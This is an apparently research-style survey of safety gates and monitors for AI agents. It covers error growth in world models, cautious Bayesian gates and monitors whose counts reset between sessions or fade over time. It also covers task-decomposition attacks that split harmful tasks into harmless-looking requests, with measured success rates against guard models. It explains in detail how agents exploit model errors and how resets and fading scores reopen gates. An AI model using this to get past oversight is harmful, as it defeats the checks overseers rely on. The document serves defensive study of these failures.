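Abadi and Lamport found a gap of this kind while combining two queues, each of which stores items and passes them on in order. Joined end to end, the queues should behave like one longer queue. But neither queue's contract covered both the entrance and the exit of the combined queue, so together the contracts allowed one item to enter at the same instant as another left, which the longer queue's specification forbade. The proof failed until Abadi and Lamport added the condition that different components never change their outputs simultaneously.

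They found the missing condition because their specification of the whole system covered the entrance and the exit. A proof can still succeed when an interaction involves something that no specification covers. Suppose a reporting agent at the company starts exporting a large database every night. The export slows the time-recording service, the payroll refresh finishes late, and the wages miss the bank's cutoff. The agents' contracts cover which data each may read and which payments each may make, but not how busy a server is or whether the clerk can still run payroll by hand.

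A longer list of assumptions helps only with interactions that someone has imagined, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Separating resources can be more effective. If payroll has its own copy of the hours on its own server, the reporting agent cannot slow it down, even if nobody thought of that risk. But the company cannot give every agent its own customers, staff or bank balance.

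## World-model error over long sequences

Even if every agent at the company meets its contract and every proof is valid, the proofs describe the gate's world model, not the company itself. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about computer-controlled machines, where a safety proof covers the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. A model that leaves out a €1 bank fee on each payment has a nearly correct balance after one payment, but is wrong by €500 after 500.

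### How fast an error can grow

The company's agent refreshes the payroll spreadsheet every night. Suppose the world model predicts no chance that a refresh will damage the spreadsheet, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The model's prediction for each step is then off by ε = 0.001 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event.

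Suppose the model and the real system run side by side, matched so that they give the same result as often as their probabilities allow. They diverge at each step with probability at most ε, so the chance that they have diverged by step *T* is at most *T*ε. The probability of any event over the whole trace therefore differs between them by at most *T*ε. With ε = 0.001, the bound over 500 steps is 0.5, so if the certified risk of a violation is 1%, the real risk could be as high as 51%.

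*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that such sums overestimate the error, because runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. Correcting for this gives 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵀ*, or 39%, which is exactly the chance that at least one of the 500 refreshes damages the spreadsheet.

Costs can grow faster than probabilities. Suppose a damaged spreadsheet costs the company €100 a night until someone repairs it, and nobody checks it. After *t* refreshes, the chance of damage is at most *t*ε, so the expected cost of the next night is off by at most €100 × *t*ε. Over *T* nights, the total error is at most €100 × ε*T*(*T* − 1)/2, or €12,475 for 500 nights. Lobel and Parr's tighter version gives about €10,600. Doubling the number of nights roughly quadruples the first bound, because an early error affects every later night.

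Total variation has a drawback: if the model predicts a balance that is one cent too high, the distance is 1, the same as for a balance that is €1 million too high. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how far apart the predicted and real states are. Let ε now be the largest error that one step can add, and suppose that taking the same action in two different states multiplies the gap between them by at most *L*. An existing error *e* then becomes at most *Le* + ε after the next step. Starting from no error, the error after *T* steps is at most

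ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1)) = ε(*L^T* − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or *T*ε if *L* = 1. With ε = 0.001:

| Steps | *L* = 0.95 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 346 |

The missing bank fee has *L* = 1. A charge missing from a debt that grows by 5% per step has *L* = 1.05. Values below 1 describe systems that settle down, such as a room with a thermostat. After ten steps the three cases look almost the same, so a short test provides little information about a long run.

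### Measured error in learned world models

A language model can act as a world model by predicting what an agent will observe after each action. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this for several text environments. It predicted the next step correctly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld (a game of household tasks), 98.6% in SciWorld (a game of science experiments) and 79% in WebShop (a simulated online shop).

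Agents then did whole tasks inside the model, and their actions were replayed in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replays succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked directly in the real environment. The figure was 91% in SciWorld and 67% in WebShop. These ratios do not reflect errors that had no effect on whether the task succeeded.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that two kinds of language model became less accurate over the course of a run. Between the first five steps and those after the 25th, the share of checks on the simulated state that passed fell from 96.8% to 91.7% for one kind and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the other. The failure rates rose to a little under three times their starting values, which is far from explosive. But a model that fails about one check in ten is a poor basis for certifying a 1% risk.

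Other models get worse much faster. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of learned models in simple simulated worlds, one model's error started fairly low but then grew exponentially. Errors on one task fell over time because a spinning object came to rest, as expected when *L* is below 1. *PAN* (2025) compares several models over one to nine actions. All lost consistency, at very different rates, and good predictions of a single step did not imply stability over nine steps.

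### Agents that find the model's mistakes

The bounds above require ε to be the largest error over all states and actions. Designers usually measure the average error on recorded runs, and an agent may choose actions that are rare in those runs.

A gate makes this worse because it blocks the harmful requests the model gets right. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to make a harmful payment and the model correctly predicts harm for 9,990 of them. A test on a random sample of these would measure its accuracy at about 99.9%. But the gate refuses those 9,990, so every harmful payment that passes is one of the ten the model gets wrong. An agent that keeps varying its request after each refusal may well find one of them, even if it is only trying to get an invoice paid.

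In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to simulate the game ALFWorld and had an agent do tasks inside the simulation. The agent succeeded in 97% of them, but when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. In one task, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The simulation wrongly treated the object as in place from then on, so the agent appeared to finish the task.

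Long and colleagues then gave the simulator a reference file built from recorded runs and an explicit record of the current state. Success inside the simulation fell to 88%, while success on replay rose to 85%. In SciWorld, success on replay rose less, from 45% to 60%. In both games, agents did better in the less accurate simulation, so success inside a world model is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

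*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some mistakes of this kind are almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. If an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, any model that doesn't rank all policies equally must either rank them all correctly or reverse at least one pair. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

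The reversal may be tiny, so its size matters more than whether it exists. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model's total variation error is at most ε, and the agent gives less weight to later rewards. If the agent's effective planning horizon is shorter than √(*g*/ε) steps, one policy cannot score more than *g* higher in the model while the other earns more than *g* more in reality. With ε = 0.001, this limit *g* is about 0.1 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 10 for a horizon of 100. To plan ten times as far ahead with the same *g*, a designer must reduce ε by a factor of 100.

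Exploitation of model errors is not always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans inside a learned model. Its predicted and actual rewards differed little on a jointed-pendulum swing-up task, probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every step.

### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A designer who doesn't know which model is right can use several at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate with a list of theories, each of which predicts what the gate will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. The gate gives every theory a starting weight, called its prior, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the theories that predict the observations best.

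Suppose the company's agent proposes to pay a supplier in advance. Under one theory, which has 99% of the weight, the supplier is sound and the chance of losing the money is 0.01%. Under the other, the supplier is close to bankruptcy and the chance is 20%. The weighted average is about 0.2%, so a gate with a 1% threshold would approve the payment if it used the average. A cautious gate uses the highest risk among the plausible theories, which is 20%, and blocks the payment.

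This protects the company only if the true theory counts as plausible. Let *P* be the true theory's prior and *w* its current share of the total weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *w* never falls below δ*P*. The proof uses a supermartingale, as some barrier certificates do. The expected value of 1/*w* never rises, and 1/*w* starts at 1/*P*, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ*P*) is at most δ.

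A gate can therefore treat every theory with a weight of at least δ*P* as plausible. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly larger set. With *P* = 1% and δ = 5%, the cutoff is 0.05%, so the bankruptcy theory remains plausible until its weight falls below 0.05%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gate never underestimates the risk of any action, however long the run. The company therefore accounts for its uncertainty about the true theory once for the whole run, not separately for each action.

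The risk that the gate allows for each action still adds up. If it approves 1,000 actions with a risk of up to 0.001 each, the union bound on the total risk is 1 even before adding δ, so the bound provides no guarantee.

An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows that risk can accumulate over a sequence of actions even when the world model has no error. An agent could pull up to 25 times on a machine with ten levers, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a set level. The rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten bits, which gave 1,024 theories with equal priors. The researchers tested several gates, which blocked pulls whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold, and ran 10,000 rounds for each. One gate was given the true theory, so its model had no error. It almost eliminated explosions with a strict threshold, but they were common with a threshold of 10%. If every pull carried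 a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The cautious gate's results depended on its cutoff. With a very low cutoff, it refused almost everything, so the agent earned little. With a high cutoff, it rarely refused and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous levers.

A designer could deduct the cautious estimate for each action from a risk budget. With a budget of 0.5% and δ = 0.5%, the chance of harm over the whole run would be at most 1%. But the estimates are often much too high, so the budget might run out after very little work.

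The theorem also needs the true theory to be on the list from the start. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only two theories, one with a 60% chance of heads and the other with a 40% chance. The weight then swings between them forever, however much data is collected. Nobody can write down a complete true theory of a company or know its prior, so the cutoff δ*P* is a guess. The gate would also need a machine-learned approximation of the weights. This is another imperfect model that the agent could search for loopholes, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop it from finding them.

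### Comparing predictions with what happens

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that planners regularly return to observed evidence instead of trusting one long prediction. In the bank fee example, the gate can read the real balance after each payment, so the error never exceeds one fee. In the spreadsheet example, a check every morning would reduce the expected cost over 500 nights from about €10,600 to about €50. The chance that at least one refresh does damage stays at 39%, because the check comes after the refresh.

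Real observations also help learned models. In one test, when Li and colleagues started their simulated shop from real search results, its consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

Another remedy is a model that returns a set of possible outcomes, like the earlier one that allowed for any hotel fee up to €40. As long as the set contains the real outcome, an agent gains nothing by searching for the model's mistakes. But the sets widen over time, just as errors do. Ten bookings with such a fee leave the total uncertain by €400 unless the gate checks the actual charges along the way.

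Learned models can approximate such a set with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models because small ensembles, such as five models, are inadequate over long runs. Even 100 models can all make the same mistake if none of their training data contains the fee.

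A gate can also stop the agent when an observation falls outside the predicted set. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) build monitors that check whether each new measurement is consistent with the verified model, and switch to a safe controller if it isn't. They prove that the monitors preserve the safety guarantee as long as the sensors work within their stated accuracy.

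Measurement error makes slow drift hard to notice. Suppose an account should hold a constant balance, and the gate receives readings that are accurate to within €10. Two readings of the same balance can then differ by up to €20. If the readings are €500, €515, €530 and €545, each is within €20 of the one before, so a monitor that compares neighbouring readings raises no alarm. Mitsch and Platzer calculate that such a monitor can miss a total deviation of 2Δ(*n* + 1) after *n* steps, where Δ is the measurement error. In this example, that is €80 after three steps.

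Their monitor keeps the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. The first reading allows €490 to €510, and the second narrows this to €505 to €510. The third allows only €520 to €540, which doesn't overlap with that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. It needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the full history.

The three remedies catch different errors:

| Error in the model | Observing the real state | Predicting a set | Stopping on a mismatch |
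|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a €1 fee | Corrects the balance after each payment | Works if the set allows for the fee | Stops after the first payment |
| It says damage is impossible | Limits how long the damage lasts | Works if the set includes damage | Stops after the first damaged refresh |
| It gives a 1% risk as 0.1% | Limits how long the damage lasts | Works if the set includes a risk of 1% | Misses it at first, since one failure fits both figures |
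| It omits the clerk's fading skill | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Stopping on a mismatch prevents further harm but can't undo the action that revealed the error. Mitsch and Platzer emphasise that a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else, and neither can an agent that has already sent an email.

All three miss the clerk's skill because nothing the gate observes depends on it. The clerk also loses the skill slowly, so even a gate that tested the clerk after every refresh would detect no clear change from one night to the next. Software can hide effects too. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, which may produce no message. The loss becomes visible only when someone tries to open the file.

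Bengio and colleagues' cautious gate has an advantage here, because evidence never changes the relative weight of two theories that predict the same observations. A theory that the clerk is forgetting the export would therefore remain as plausible as an otherwise identical theory that the clerk remembers it, and the gate could block further refreshes. But someone would have to put the forgetting theory on the list and give it enough weight. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about an agent that might tamper with the record of harm.

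A more practical answer is to test things that ordinary work does not reveal. The rule that someone must run payroll by hand every 90 days tests the clerk's skill. Backups need a test too, because the gate checks only that four files exist. Restoring one to a spare machine would show whether the company could use it.

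## Keeping the count between sessions

Suppose the company's gate keeps its running total *S* only while the agent is working. Every morning the agent starts a new session and continues from its notes from the day before, but *S* goes back to zero and no longer includes the money already spent. The €20,000 limit therefore becomes €20,000 a day.

Many agents now work in cycles without supervision. A person sets a goal, and the agent looks for work in places such as an inbox, does it, checks the result, saves what it learned and decides whether to continue. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) describes a system that develops software this way for days. Each cycle starts with the software and test evidence from the previous one.

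Safeguards usually keep much less from one session to the next. Wu and colleagues report that every comparable defence they know of resets its record of risk when a cycle ends. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) also finds that existing defences cover only one session at a time.

### Limits that last one session

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets agents make payments within a "payment session". The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a $100 budget and expires after 60 minutes. If a company's software opened a new session every hour, its agent could spend $2,400 a day without exceeding any session's budget.

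In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a second model can review actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The total lasts only for the session, and the second model resumes reviewing after one approval from the user. If no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions an engineer who had started 2,425 sessions, each with a new count. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewing model lacks context. A session count is enough to detect that, but it doesn't limit cumulative harm.

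Instructions can also be lost. If a user says "don't push", the reviewing model rereads that message before each decision, but Claude Code may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

A safeguard that starts afresh each cycle has a new chance to fail each time. If it has an independent 5% chance of missing an attack in each cycle, the chance of at least one miss passes 50% after 14 cycles. Real safeguards often block the same content every time, so the risk may grow more slowly. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks got past an ordinary safeguard in 2.9% of 5-cycle runs, and in 6.2% of both 10-cycle and 20-cycle runs.

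### What the monitor has to remember

An episode is a full series of cycles. Wu and colleagues' theorem about matching observations applies to whole episodes, even if the cycles aren't independent. If everything a monitor sees over an episode, including any saved notes that the agent reads back, has the same distribution in harmful and harmless episodes, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

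Resetting the monitor doesn't create this problem by itself, because the agent's notes may reveal what happened earlier. To solve it, the monitor needs evidence from outside the observations it already has, because stored copies of those observations also have the same distribution, however long they are kept.

Suppose a manager refuses an invoice on Monday, and it comes back on Thursday with an approval dated the week before. The paperwork looks complete, but a ledger of refusals would show that the approval is older than the refusal, and the gate could then require a new approval. The gate has to check the ledger before it pays the invoice, or it will detect the mistake only after payment.

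Wu and colleagues built a system called LoopHarness that keeps such ledgers outside the agent, along with a risk score and a count of suspicious irreversible actions. Cryptographic codes link the entries in the agent's memory, so LoopHarness can detect tampering after a restart. If it finds any, it restores an earlier version of the memory but leaves the counts alone. The company's gate needs the same exception for *S*, because if an administrator restored its whole database from last week's backup, *S* would fall to last week's total.

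### Why a fading score reopens the gate

Many designs lower an agent's risk score over time so that one odd event doesn't restrict the agent forever. Suppose a gate blocks sensitive actions while the score is at least 0.5, and multiplies the score by 0.7 after each quiet cycle. A warning raises the score to 0.8. The score falls to 0.56 after one quiet cycle and to 0.392 after two, when the gate allows sensitive actions again.

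For a warning of size *ρ*, a threshold *θ* and a factor *γ*, the number of quiet cycles needed is

⌊ln(*ρ*/*θ*) / ln(1/*γ*)⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here the fraction is 1.32, which gives two cycles. The wait is the same whether the agent runs for ten cycles or ten million. Slower fading only lengthens it: with a factor of 0.99 the gate reopens after 47 quiet cycles, or about two days for an agent that works hourly.

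Wu and colleagues tested these numbers with a sensitive task that an earlier warning should have blocked. The table shows how often the task went ahead anyway:

| Quiet cycles after the warning | Score restarts each cycle | Score fades | Score is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

In some newer designs, an agent regains trust through routine work. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. An anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After two anomalies in a row, the agent loses permission to write, and a third confines it to a sandbox. But after a single anomaly, 79 normal outcomes bring the score back to 0.8, so an agent that misbehaved once in every 80 actions would keep its full permissions indefinitely. *Agent Control Protocol*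 (2026) pauses an agent after three refusals within ten minutes. This catches a burst, but an agent refused once every six minutes, or 240 times a day, would never trigger the pause.

A quiet cycle is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if a problem would probably have shown up by then. If the score represented the odds that something is wrong, multiplying it by 0.7 after a quiet cycle would be right for a problem that shows up in 30% of cycles, but a problem that shows up in 1% of cycles would call for a factor of 0.99. If an attacker is deliberately waiting, a quiet cycle is no reason to lower the score.

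LoopHarness makes its score permanent only after a fixed rule detects a breach, such as altered memory or refused work coming back without new approval. The effect of a model's risk estimate on the score still fades. An authorised deletion doesn't raise the score, however important the file, because otherwise ordinary work would gradually restrict the agent.

### A bound that does not grow with the run

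LoopHarness also stops the whole episode when its count of suspicious irreversible actions reaches a limit. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions in an episode is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | The count at which the episode stops | 3 |
| *m* | The most irreversible actions possible in one cycle | 2 |
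| *δ* | The lowest chance that a reviewer catches a cycle with an unauthorised action that passed the rules | 0.5 |

The rules require each action to have a valid permission token, stay within the goal's scope, come from a source with the authority to request it, and fall under the goal's contract. LoopHarness counts every irreversible action that violates any of these requirements. At the last check before the episode stops, the count is at most *B* − 1. At most *m* more actions can go through before the next check, so the total never exceeds *B* − 1 + *m*, which is 4 in the example.

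Other unauthorised actions pass all the rules, and only the reviewer, which relies partly on a language model, can catch them. Each cycle that contains such an action has a probability of at least *δ* of ending the episode, so the expected number of these cycles is at most 1/*δ*, or 2. Each contains at most *m* actions, which adds *m*/*δ* = 4 to the bound and brings the total to 8, however many cycles the agent runs.

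The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through one counted gate, with at most *m* per cycle, and that the count never falls during the episode, even after a restart. The first 4 depends only on these conditions, so it requires no trust in a model and would hold even if the reviewer were working with the agent. The other 4 depends on *δ* holding in every situation, including those an attacker sets up. If the true figure were 5%, that part would rise to 40 and the total to 44.

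Wu and colleagues probed *δ* with 18 variants of an adaptive attack. LoopHarness stopped at least 50.8% of the attempts in every variant, or 39.2% when the reviewer used the same model as the agent. These figures include attempts that break the rules, so they don't establish a value for *δ*.

The bound limits an average, so in the example the chance of 12 or more unauthorised actions that pass the rules could still be as high as 1 in 32. Like any count of irreversible actions, the bound also does not measure how much damage each action does.

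The company's 41 payments would not count towards *B*, because each one passes the rules. Wu and colleagues exclude such actions because a long series of approved payments would otherwise look like a runaway agent. The company would still need its own limit of €20,000. The bound also covers only one episode. If the company started a new episode and count every week, the weekly bounds would add up to 416 actions a year, much as renewing a privacy budget allows the same privacy loss again.

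### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness on 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark with simulated tools. Each episode had ten cycles, and each attack introduced one of five violations into the records around a task, such as submitting a finished job again. Over 1,000 attack episodes, 0.1% of violations succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for five alternatives, which ranged from no safeguards to an audit after the episode. In matching episodes without an attack, LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks, close to the 97.4% completed without safeguards.

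The gap is large partly because the researchers designed each violation to break a rule that LoopHarness checks. For four of the five kinds, the evidence was visible only in records from several cycles, which the alternatives did not combine. Switching off the matching part of LoopHarness raised each kind's success rate by at least 96 percentage points. This is good evidence that the parts work as designed, but not that real failures will break the same rules. In the earlier test, the attacks left evidence within a cycle. The ordinary safeguard let through up to 6.2% of them, and LoopHarness let none through. That smaller improvement may be closer to what a company would see. All the results come from simulations with one random seed and one combination of models.

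In a separate test, an attacker tried only to trigger the permanent block. LoopHarness did not complete the full set of tasks in any episode, while four of the five alternatives completed it in every episode. LoopHarness had no procedure for lifting the block.

False alarms could have the same effect without an attacker. If each cycle has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a permanent block has a 63% chance of stopping a harmless agent within 100 cycles. LoopHarness never halted a clean episode in these tests, but the longest had 20 cycles. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a supermartingale, as some barrier certificates do, to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run below a chosen level, such as 1%.

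### Who may clear a total

Wu and colleagues suggest lifting a restriction through an authenticated decision about that specific restriction, not just because time has passed. Under the rule in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a failure is cleared only when a qualified reviewer resolves it or takes responsibility for it under a recorded policy, so referring it to a person isn't enough. The log must include the reviewer, the outcome, the version of the rule and the reason.

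The evidence required to lower a total should depend on what the total measures. A spending total should fall only when spending is reversed, such as by a refund that has reached the bank. If the company decides it can afford more, it should raise the limit and leave the total unchanged. A risk score measures suspicion, which an explanation can remove. If an administrator shows that a routine update changed a memory file, the reviewer can clear that warning but should leave unrelated warnings in place. The agent's own report should not be enough evidence in either case.

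People review poorly when they have to approve things constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions. Requests to clear a total should therefore be rare and show the reviewer the total and the evidence behind it.

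### What long records cost in privacy

A monitor can't compare sessions if nobody keeps records of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it fails to catch misuse spread across sessions and accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read this data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in cases such as an automated warning, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

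Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's newer design lets them store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity and send warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI sees only the type and severity of a warning unless the customer chooses to share more, but it can still withdraw the no-retention option for particular customers if it needs to investigate a severe risk. Neither company's announcement gives detection rates.

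A 30-day window is also a reset, because a monitor cannot connect an event today with one from two months ago. The company can avoid this for its payments by deleting old invoices and keeping only *S*, which reveals very little about anyone. This works because the company knows what to count. A monitor looking for a pattern that nobody has named in advance needs the contents, which are the most sensitive part of the record.

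Scores can also outlast the evidence needed to check them. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as violating its rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A reviewer deciding in the fourth year whether to clear a score could no longer read the chat to check whether the score was right.

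## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

In the payroll example, an analyst asked how many employees earn over €60,000, and then how many employees other than Anna do. Suppose the analyst wanted to know about Anna from the start and sent the two questions from different accounts. Each account's record would show only one ordinary headcount, and the analyst would subtract one count from the other on paper.

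In what researchers call *task decomposition*, a person splits a forbidden task into requests that look harmless and then combines the answers. A check on each request can't distinguish this person from a manager who sends the same words to plan next year's budget. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that the user remembers every answer even though the model starts each conversation afresh.

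The person can also spread the requests across accounts, days and different companies' models, so that each provider's records contain only a fragment of the task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that several models can together enable misuse even if each is safe by itself.

Whether a defence works depends on whether a monitor would recognise the harmful task if it had all the pieces side by side, whether any monitor does have them all, and whether each piece is so useful to other people that refusing it would do more harm than it prevents.

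### Cases that AI companies have reported

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) draws examples from AI companies' threat reports. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators broke their intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible on its own. OpenAI described people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used its models for cover letters and interview answers.

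AI companies can also be the victims. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. Training a model on another model's answers takes a great many of them, and no single answer causes the harm.

These reports show that splitting happens but not how often, because a company can describe only the cases it noticed. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules, but the number of accounts it missed is unknown.

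### Recognising the pieces side by side

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Attacks using the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The researchers then added a small monitor that judges the accumulated requests each time a new one arrives. It stopped 93% of the attacks and remained effective when they mixed in unrelated tasks.

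*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a smaller study with 50 tasks, had less encouraging results. Its monitors distinguished malicious from harmless intentions with up to 86% accuracy, but did much worse when the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless steps. One difference is that Chen, Joshi and colleagues carefully tuned their monitor's instructions, while the smaller study used off-the-shelf models.

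GPT-4o is an old model, so its 87% is weak evidence about current ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company with databases, file storage and chat. When given the tasks whole, six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of them and completed at most 2.8%. When given the tasks in pieces, the same six refused a step in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks and completed 43% to 68% in full. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes rather than refusals.

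Kothamasu and colleagues also showed the steps one at a time to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot harmful requests. These models classified about 97% of the steps as harmless. The study did not test a monitor that reads the steps together.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such monitors on agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. With Gemma 4, an open-weight model from 2026, most versions of the monitor caught 78% to 96% of the harmful runs while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. So a recent model can usually recognise a harmful task split into harmless requests when it sees all of the requests.

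The monitors did worse on timing. The first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of harmful runs, depending on the monitor. Most of the other alarms came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work. An early alarm still stops an attack, but it suggests that the monitor is reacting to the topic, which honest users also ask about. Most of the monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step.

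A 10% false-alarm rate is also far too high for general use. If one conversation in 10,000 belongs to an attack, a monitor with that rate raises about 1,000 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### When no conversation contains all the pieces

These monitors read one conversation at a time. If each conversation contains only one piece of the task, a monitor has no advantage over a memoryless gate, and its 93% success rate does not measure how well it would perform in that case.

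A defender's chances of detecting a split task depend on where its parts are combined. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's history between steps to imitate someone with several accounts. But all the steps changed the same company's systems, so a gate in front of those systems could record every change, whichever account requested it. If the person is collecting answers instead, there is no shared system to inspect. As Isak and Dressman note, the provider then has to use its own records to reconstruct what the person has collected.

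In a test of nine models, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained the whole harmful task, 26% when its parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. For two of the models, splitting the task made little difference.

Their detector, Magnet, uses a list in which experts have broken each kind of attack into components. After every conversation, a language model marks which components the answers supplied, and Magnet adds them to the user's record. It raises an alarm when the record contains a large enough share of any attack. Isak and Dressman compared it with two alternatives on 336 test cases:

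| What the detector judges | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| All components the user has obtained | 75.0% | about 95% |

Keeping a record for each user made a large difference, while the choice between the two kinds of record mattered much less. The high share of correct alarms would drop in ordinary traffic, because attacks are much rarer there than in this test.

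Magnet also can't detect an attack that no expert has listed, and the test assumed one account per attacker. A user's record never shrinks, so waiting doesn't help an attacker. But a security firm that uses one account for years may collect every component for honest reasons, and, as with split cash deposits, the record doesn't show the purpose.

Brown and colleagues tried a similar approach with older models, keeping each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30. Their best monitor ranked a harmful user above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 71% for ranking single requests. False alarms rose considerably when most of an attacker's requests were harmless.

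### What a refusal saves and what it costs

Refusing to write cover letters would inconvenience impostors, but nearly everyone who asks for one wants an honest job. A provider can weigh the two effects. Let *p* be the share of requests for a piece that come from people who want the harmful total, *H* the harm each of them would do, *q* the chance that a refusal stops them, and *V* the value of the answer to anyone else. Refusing is worthwhile if

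*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*V*

Suppose one request in a million is malicious, a successful attack would do €10 million of harm, and a refusal stops one attacker in ten. Each refusal then saves €1 on average. If the answer is worth €2 to an honest user, the provider should give it. If the harm would be €10 billion, each refusal saves €1,000 and the provider should refuse. Nobody knows these numbers accurately, but the comparison shows why refusing harmless-looking requests makes sense only in a few fields.

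The chance *q* is small when the attacker can get the piece elsewhere. Brown and colleagues measured how much a well-guarded model adds to what an attacker's own model can do. On difficult multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, one open-weight model scored 34% alone, partly because it refused some of them. It scored 71% with GPT-5's answers to the split questions. Another open-weight model scored 73% either way. On this test, refusals by GPT-5 would have hindered someone using the first model but not someone using the second.

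### Limiting what a set of answers reveals

A provider that can't tell who is malicious could instead limit what its answers reveal to anyone. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a limit of this kind, inspired by differential privacy. If an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the leakage is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀)

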